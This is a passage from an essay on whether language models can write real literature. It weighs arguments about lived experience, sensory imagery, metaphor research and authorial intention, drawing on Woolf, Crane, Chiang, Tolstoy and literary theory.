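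Kriss thinks this also explains the odd imagery in machine-written fiction. Models use sensory words because good prose tends to contain them, but they have no experience to connect the words to, so they apply them to things that nobody can sense. In Altman's story about grief, sorrow tastes of metal and a Thursday tastes of almost-Friday.

"Never" is too strong, because a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives "plateful" some probability after "the great", and one that has memorised the novel could repeat the line. A more defensible claim is that a model without experience won't produce images like this often enough, or for good enough reasons, to be a great writer.

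Some of the reasons for this image are in the book itself. Much of the novel's first part leads up to a dinner Mrs Ramsay gives, where a dish of fruit makes her think of "a trophy fetched from the bottom of the sea, of Neptune's banquet". This reverses the image on the quay, where she sees the sea as a meal. A writer could make that connection by working on the text, without ever having been hungry. But Woolf still had to notice that a bay can look like a full plate, and Kriss's argument is about that step.

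### Writers who had not been there

Woolf set the novel in the Hebrides without having been there, and based the view on the Cornish bay where she spent her childhood summers. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he published *The Red Badge of Courage*, his novel about the American Civil War, in 1895. He was 23, and the war had ended thirty years earlier. Some veterans assumed that he had fought, and one colonel claimed to remember him from Antietam. Crane later reported on a war between Greece and Turkey, and concluded that his novel had described battle accurately.

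He had read veterans' memoirs in a magazine. According to a friend, he complained that the soldiers described what they did but were "emotionless as rocks" about how it felt. He had to get the feeling elsewhere, and he said he had learned about conflict on the football field. The novel's most famous image, of a red sun "pasted in the sky like a wafer", joins two things he had certainly seen.

Crane's example therefore shows that a writer doesn't need to have lived through the events of a story. It is still consistent with Kriss's argument, because Crane had been frightened, cold and tired, and could transfer those feelings to a battlefield.

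Helen Keller is a closer comparison. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and learned about colours and sounds only from language. Critics complained when she wrote about them. At eleven she wrote a story called "The Frost King", which closely resembled a published story that somebody had spelled into her hand and that she had forgotten. She later wrote that "what I read becomes the very substance and texture of my mind". But Keller could touch, taste and smell, and she knew hunger. No human writer has lacked every sense, so no human case can settle whether literature needs lived experience.

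Defenders of models usually reply that the training text contains other people's experience. *LLMs and Literature* answers a critic who thinks a writer needs adrenaline and a fear of death. It argues that readers need glands to be moved by a story about a grudge, but the writer doesn't need to hold a grudge. A commenter adds that models have been trained on so much writing by people with glands that they have "very functional virtual glands."

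Models have learned a good deal about bodies from text. The essay's author recalls that when GPT-2 wrote love scenes, characters would take off their trousers two or three times within a few sentences. GPT-5.2 kept track of the clothes without difficulty. But this is knowledge of what bodies do, and Crane complained that written records can be full of what people did and leave out how it felt. The training text now includes Crane and many other writers who tried to describe how things felt, so a model has much more to learn from than he had. Whether that is enough depends on what models write.

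### Too much sensory language, or too little

In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) compared 1,000 stories people posted on Reddit with 19,000 that 19 models wrote from the same prompts. They scored the stories on 12 scales, using people's ratings of individual words. Six scales covered the senses, including internal sensations such as stomach ache. Five covered parts of the body, and one measured how concrete the words were.

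Every model differed significantly from people on at least ten scales, although the differences were fairly small. Most of the Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less sensory language than people, while Google's Gemini models used more. Given a prompt about God visiting everybody in disguise, Gemini 2.0 Flash began its story with a "chipped ceramic mug" and rain against a window. Phi 4's narrator claimed "an uncanny knack for noticing the peculiarities in everyday life", but the opening didn't mention any peculiarities.

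None of these models has a body, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why some use more sensory words than people do and others use fewer. Training on images doesn't explain the difference either, since a Llama model that can process images also used fewer.

Hicke and colleagues looked for a cause in post-training. They examined 44,848 pairs of chatbot responses from a public collection, each with one response marked as better. The rejected responses contained more sensory language of most kinds. Most of the models that used too little sensory language tended to avoid the kinds that were common in rejected responses. The researchers conclude that models may underuse sensory language "because we asked them not to". The evidence is only a correlation across 12 scales, and the correlation was reversed for the Gemini models.

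Counting words also can't separate good images from bad ones, since "plateful" and "tastes of almost-Friday" would both raise a story's score. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), GPT-4.1 used more figures of speech than any other model and put a simile in all 100 of its texts. The human texts used metaphors and similes in a more balanced way. At least some models produce plenty of imagery, but we still need to explain why so much of it is hollow.

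Max Read, who writes the newsletter Read Max, doubts Kriss's explanation. He thinks it just as likely that models attach tastes and colours to abstractions because this is an easy effect that impresses people reading quickly, and developers tune chatbots to please those readers.

If Kriss is right, a base model should write hollow sensory images about as often as the assistant that developers make from it, because neither has any experience. If Read is right, post-training should make these images more common. None of these studies compared a base model with its assistant, but doing so would be easy with open models such as Olmo.

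### Metaphor as a test of experience

Readers have complained about models' metaphors for years. In *Art or Artifice?*, four of the experts Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited said the models' stories contained incoherent or clichéd metaphors.

The commenter who wrote about virtual glands tests each new model's metaphors and expects about a third of them to fail. In a fantasy story by Claude Opus 4.6, he found sunlight falling in "long golden razors". He could not see what razors added, since sunlight has soft edges and nothing in the scene was in danger of being cut. But he admired the next paragraph, which compares a character's face to a cliff, perfectly legible to anyone who can read geology. From that comparison, readers learn that the face is hard to read and that the heroine can read it. He is puzzled that models do so poorly at metaphor, because it seems to depend mostly on symbolism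 and cultural knowledge, which they handle well.

Psychologists have studied how much of this knowledge comes from the body. The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* summarises a study that compared people with ordinary colour vision, colour-blind people, painters and ChatGPT. Researchers asked each group to match colours to abstract words and to explain metaphors, including unfamiliar ones such as "It was a very pink party".

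In *Statistical or Embodied*, colour-blind people gave much the same answers about colour as people who see colours normally, so language seems to teach a good deal about what colours mean. Painters were the most likely to draw on physical experience of colour when explaining new metaphors. According to the abstract, ChatGPT matched colours to words consistently, but not in the way people did, and it often became incoherent when asked to explain a new metaphor or reverse its own associations.

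This suggests that experience adds something even when most understanding comes from language. But colour-blind people usually see some colours. Explaining a metaphor is also a different skill from making one, and many poets would be poor at explaining them.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on scales that people had already used. Some scales did not directly concern the senses, such as how exciting a word is. Others asked how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or by moving parts of the body. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agree with one another. This is the number of scales on which they found no sign that it did worse:

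| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | Gemini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The order fits Kriss's argument, since the models did worst where the body matters most. Yet GPT-4 did much better than the others, and the models that had trained on images came closer to people on visual scales. All four models are now several generations old. A gap that shrinks this quickly is weak evidence for what models can never do.

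In *On choosing the vehicles of metaphors without a body*, Mangiaterra, Barattieri di San Pietro and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 models a task that people had done earlier, which was to complete metaphors about abstract nouns, such as "Boredom is a ___", with a concrete noun. People preferred things that are hard to handle physically, like a cloud or a rainbow. The models showed no such preference, which the researchers take as a sign that the models lack bodily experience. A model with 1.5 billion weights was no more sensitive to how easily things can be handled than one with 124 million, but both models date from 2019.

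The result also shows the limits of using average people as a standard. Woolf compared the bay to a plate, which is very easy to handle. Her image would hardly have been better if she had followed the average preference and compared the bay to a cloud. The experiment tested metaphors for abstractions, though, so it doesn't cover her image of the sea.

Text may also contain more sensory knowledge than models ordinarily use. According to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), telling a text-only model to "see" what a caption describes makes its internal representation more like that of a model trained on images. In one example, the model wrote about geography and culture without the instruction, and about fried rice, omelette and sauce with it.

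None of these experiments tested Kriss's claim that a model can't produce an image as good as Woolf's. Researchers could test it by asking novelists and current models for one image each for the same new scenes, then having expert readers judge them blind. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts already preferred the fine-tuned models' pages to those of trained writers, even though only the writers had bodies. That result is some evidence against Kriss's claim, although those models had learned from authors who had come up with many of the images first.

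### Noticing what nobody has written down

Suppose a woman visiting her father in hospital notices that he thanks every nurse by name but no longer uses her name. If nobody has recorded this, no model can have been trained on it. She can put it in a novel, and readers will learn something about fathers or illness that they had not found in books. On this view, a model might write sentences as good as any novelist's and still only rearrange what other people have noticed.

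A model could invent the same detail by combining descriptions of hospitals, embarrassment and memory from its training data. Novelists invent such details too. But the woman knows that hers happened, while the model's version is only a plausible guess. Readers who have sat in similar rooms can tell whether the guess is convincing, so it can still become a good detail. But a model might produce hundreds of unconvincing details for each one that readers recognise, and someone with relevant experience may have to choose between them.

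The argument from noticing also mixes up experience with information. Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway* (1925) includes a shell-shocked veteran of the First World War. A model trained only on text from before 1914 could not have described London after the war, but neither could a novelist who had been asleep throughout those years. The novelist would have a body, but both would lack information about what had happened. A fairer test would be to give such a model newspapers and medical reports from the following decade, but no fiction, and see whether it could write a character whom readers found as revealing as Woolf's.

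Models can also take in things that nobody has put into words. *Artificial Fiction* (Bornfree, 2026), an essay from the GPT-3 period, describes *1 the Road*, a 2018 novel that a program generated from data a car gathered on a trip from New York to New Orleans. The journey was new and the data came directly from the world. The novel opens by saying that it was nine seventeen in the morning and the house was heavy. The time was presumably correct, but stating it offers no insight. Bornfree thought that AI novels were not great yet.

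That program was primitive by current standards, but better models don't necessarily use images well. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports a study in which people and several models wrote stories from the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored highest for coherence, whether the models had a short prompt or a more elaborate one, and their text was less predictable. Since the people and the models had the same pictures, something else must explain the difference. It could be experience, but it could also be training or the way the researchers measured coherence.

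A model could also draw material from reading and conversation. The commenter on *LLMs and Literature* suggests that a model could study the life of a well-documented person who had no talent for writing, then write the book that person might have written. People also tell chatbots things they would never publish. A model could use these much as novelists use their friends' stories, which raises the same problem of permission, but the observations would be the users' rather than the model's.

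A camera or a conversation can't supply a stake in the outcome. The woman in the hospital noticed the missing name because its absence hurt her. Wang and Zhou offer a similar explanation for why their machine-written stories scored below even pulp fiction on cultural, emotional and philosophical depth. Pulp writers follow formulas, but they write from a position in society and take sides, even if conventional ones. Wang and Zhou leave open whether models lack such a position because of their design or their training. Companies usually train assistants to be balanced and inoffensive, and those aims could make any writer's story evasive.

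Writers also find new things to say through writing itself. Poets & Writers' *Touching Grass in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a difficult writing process leads to new language and new questions, and that writers lose this when AI makes the work easier. Flower and Hayes saw something similar when writers they studied replaced a goal because of what they had discovered in a draft. This is a good reason for a novelist to avoid using AI, but a weaker reason to think that AI can't write well, because a system that drafts, criticises and revises can also produce something that wasn't in its original plan.

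### Words washed up on a beach

The claim about communication doesn't depend on these results. Chiang argues that a language model isn't using language, because language requires an intention to communicate. A dog can show its owner that it is glad she is home, and a child too young to talk can do the same. ChatGPT can produce the sentence "I am happy to see you" but is not happy to see anyone. Chiang compares its fluency to the large spots on a butterfly's wings, which birds mistake for a predator's eyes. He also considers a novel an act of communication, which doesn't have to be unlike everything before it because a particular person saying it makes it new.

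Leo Tolstoy gave an older version of this view in *What Is Art?* (1898). He thought a person makes art by deliberately passing on feelings he has lived through, so that other people feel them too. His example is a boy who meets a wolf and tells the story so well that his listeners feel his fear. Tolstoy adds that the story would still be art if the boy had never met a wolf but had often been afraid of one, and made up the encounter to share that fear. This definition includes Crane but excludes a machine that has never been afraid, even if its wolf story terrifies everyone. It is so strict that Tolstoy used it to reject Beethoven's Ninth Symphony and nearly all of his own fiction, including *War and Peace*.

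Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels went further in their 1982 essay "Against Theory". They imagine someone finding marks on a beach that spell out the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal". A wave then washes up and leaves the second stanza. The walker might decide that someone is responsible, such as Wordsworth's ghost or a living sea. If the marks are an accident, Knapp and Michaels argue, they only resemble words. They also argue that because language without intention is impossible, the only real question about computers is whether they are capable of intentions.

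Chiang is certain that today's models are not trying to communicate anything. Claude chose the rhyme word "rabbit" before it wrote the line, which shows that a model can work towards something, but aiming at a rhyme is different from wanting to tell a reader something. Research on models' internal activity might one day clarify whether they intend to communicate, though people would first have to agree on what counts as an intention.

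Other critics have tried to remove the author's intention from criticism altogether. In "The Intentional Fallacy" (1946), William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that a poet's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. They reasoned that the words of a successful poem already show what the poet was trying to do, and that a failed poem is no better for the intention behind it.

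One of Wimsatt and Beardsley's examples is the line "moving of th' earth brings harms and fears" from Donne's "A Valediction: Forbidding Mourning". A scholar who knew of Donne's interest in the new astronomy took this to mean the earth's motion round the sun. They reply that the words describe an earthquake, which does bring harm and fear, and that Donne's private reading can't override the language of the poem.

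By their standard, a machine's poem could be as good as any other. But they accept that the words of a poem come "out of a head, not out of a hat", and deny only that a poem's success should be judged by what was in the head. Their argument supports judging a machine's text by its quality, but doesn't show that the text is a poem.

Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author" (1967) describes a text as a tissue of quotations from countless parts of a culture, and holds that its unity lies in the reader rather than the writer. This could almost describe a language model's writing. But Barthes wanted to free readers from the habit of treating an author's life as the key to a book's meaning, and had no need to ask whether a text could exist without an author.

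A misprint in Herman Melville's *White-Jacket* is a test case for all of these positions. Melville wrote that a drowning sailor feels a "coiled fish of the sea" brush against him, but one edition printed "soiled". Unaware of the error, the critic F. O. Matthiessen admired the unexpected word and compared its effect to that of poets like Donne. For Knapp and Michaels, Matthiessen had found a meaning that was never there. A follower of Wimsatt and Beardsley could reply that whether "soiled" is striking in that sentence doesn't depend on who put it there. Most critics dropped the reading once they learned of the misprint, which suggests that they cared whether somebody had meant it.

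*LLMs and Literature* proposes that writing is good if it makes people think or feel. It finds no obvious reason why a text should need an intention, since a sunset across a lake can be beautiful and moving although nobody intended it. Kriss's experience of jokes that presumably no one intended gives this view some support. In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That* (2025), he recalls that early GPT models had a brilliant, deadpan sense of humour.

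The sunset shows that beauty doesn't require an intention, but not that literature is valuable only for its beauty. Readers of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* have to ask whether "I did what little had to be done" is ironic, a question that doesn't arise for a sunset. One could reply that the irony is in the text, because the narrator's later confession would give the sentence its second meaning even if waves had produced the whole novel. But a reader who trusts an author will go back and look for second meanings, while a reader who knew the novel came from waves would have no reason to expect any.

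The value of some books depends on who wrote them. Binjamin Wilkomirski's *Fragments* (1995) won prizes as a memoir of a childhood in the Nazi camps. After a journalist revealed that he had grown up in Switzerland and invented the story, his publishers withdrew the book, although the text had not changed. Unlike a novelist, a memoirist promises that the events happened. Chiang's examples, an apology and a child's fan letter to an athlete, are closer to the memoir than to the novel because they matter as part of a relationship between two particular people.

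Most readers have no such relationship with a novelist. Nobody knows who wrote *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight*, and the poem has lost little as a result. A defender of Chiang can answer that we at least know somebody wrote it, and that this is what matters. The studies of AI labels measured how much it matters to readers, but experiments can't show whether readers are right to care. Two people could agree about how a model produced a story, how well it reads and how many people it moved to tears, yet disagree about whether it is literature because they disagree about what the word should cover.

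### Who the author would be

A machine-written novel may have an author, since a person asked for it. Chiang's argument from the number of choices is partly about whether that person is the author. His example was a hundred-word prompt for a ten-thousand-word story. Altman's prompt for the story about grief had 11 words and the story had 1,172, which is nearly the same ratio.

Chiang compares AI with photography, which people did not at first regard as an art because pressing a button seemed to involve no choices, until they realised how many a good photographer makes. He accepts that using an image generator can sometimes involve many choices too. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, revising repeatedly, to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Chiang also imagines a program that needs a hundred thousand words of prompts to produce a novel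 of the same length, and says its user might deserve to be called the author. He doubts that any company would build it, because these programs appeal to people by producing far more than the user puts in.

Counting choices has problems as a way to judge art. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts amounts to only about ten yes-or-no decisions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so by Chiang's arithmetic it contributes less than a short prompt. But those few decisions might separate a forgettable story from an excellent one. A haiku is not a lesser kind of art because it has very few words. Chiang himself warns against assuming that large-scale choices are the important ones, and he thinks the artistry lies in how large and small choices relate. That is a better argument than the count, and it applies to a user who accepts whatever sentences the model produces, because that user leaves the small choices to the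 model.

Some replies to the essay object to other parts of it. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, accepts that AI art is real but doesn't consider it revolutionary. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agrees that AI was not writing good poetry but treats this as a mystery to investigate, while Chiang treats it as a consequence of the technology.

Chiang has since softened his position slightly. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), he says that a writer's medium is sentences and that he can't picture a technology giving writers more control over them. But he allows that there may be possibilities in using language models to write about language models, though he expects this to remain a niche, like art made with digital scanners. Altman's story belongs to that niche. Some novelists are more enthusiastic.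 In *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* (The Yale Review), a writer with seven published books says that after a novel failed, AI made writing feel like experimenting again.

The model's maker is another candidate. Read expects that if AI ever writes well, people will stop thinking of its work as "AI-generated" and will credit the person who wrote the prompt, perhaps along with the model's makers. He points out that large systems of people also produce films and magazine articles, and nobody calls a film "Hollywood-generated".

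But a film's writers and director decide what is in it. OpenAI's staff chose the training data and the rewards, but none of them decided that the narrator of Altman's story should say, "They don't tell you what they take." In a later twist in Knapp and Michaels's beach story, the walker sees a submarine surface and scientists climb out, delighted that their experiment has worked. The marks then become words because someone meant them. A model's developers resemble those scientists only in part, because they meant the machine to write something but did not know what it would write. Their role is more like that of Pope Julius II, who commissioned the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel but did not paint it.

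We could also credit the people who wrote the training text. That is reasonable if the model took a phrase like "a democracy of ghosts" from Nabokov, but it makes little sense for a sentence that draws slightly on millions of writers, none of whom would recognise it as their own.

If the model has no intentions, Knapp and Michaels would conclude that its pages contain no language, and Tolstoy that they contain no art. If future models do have intentions, or feelings they want to pass on, they would be authors under the same theories. A critic who excludes machines from literature because they lack intentions is therefore relying on a view of what machines are, and would have to change the verdict if that view proved wrong.
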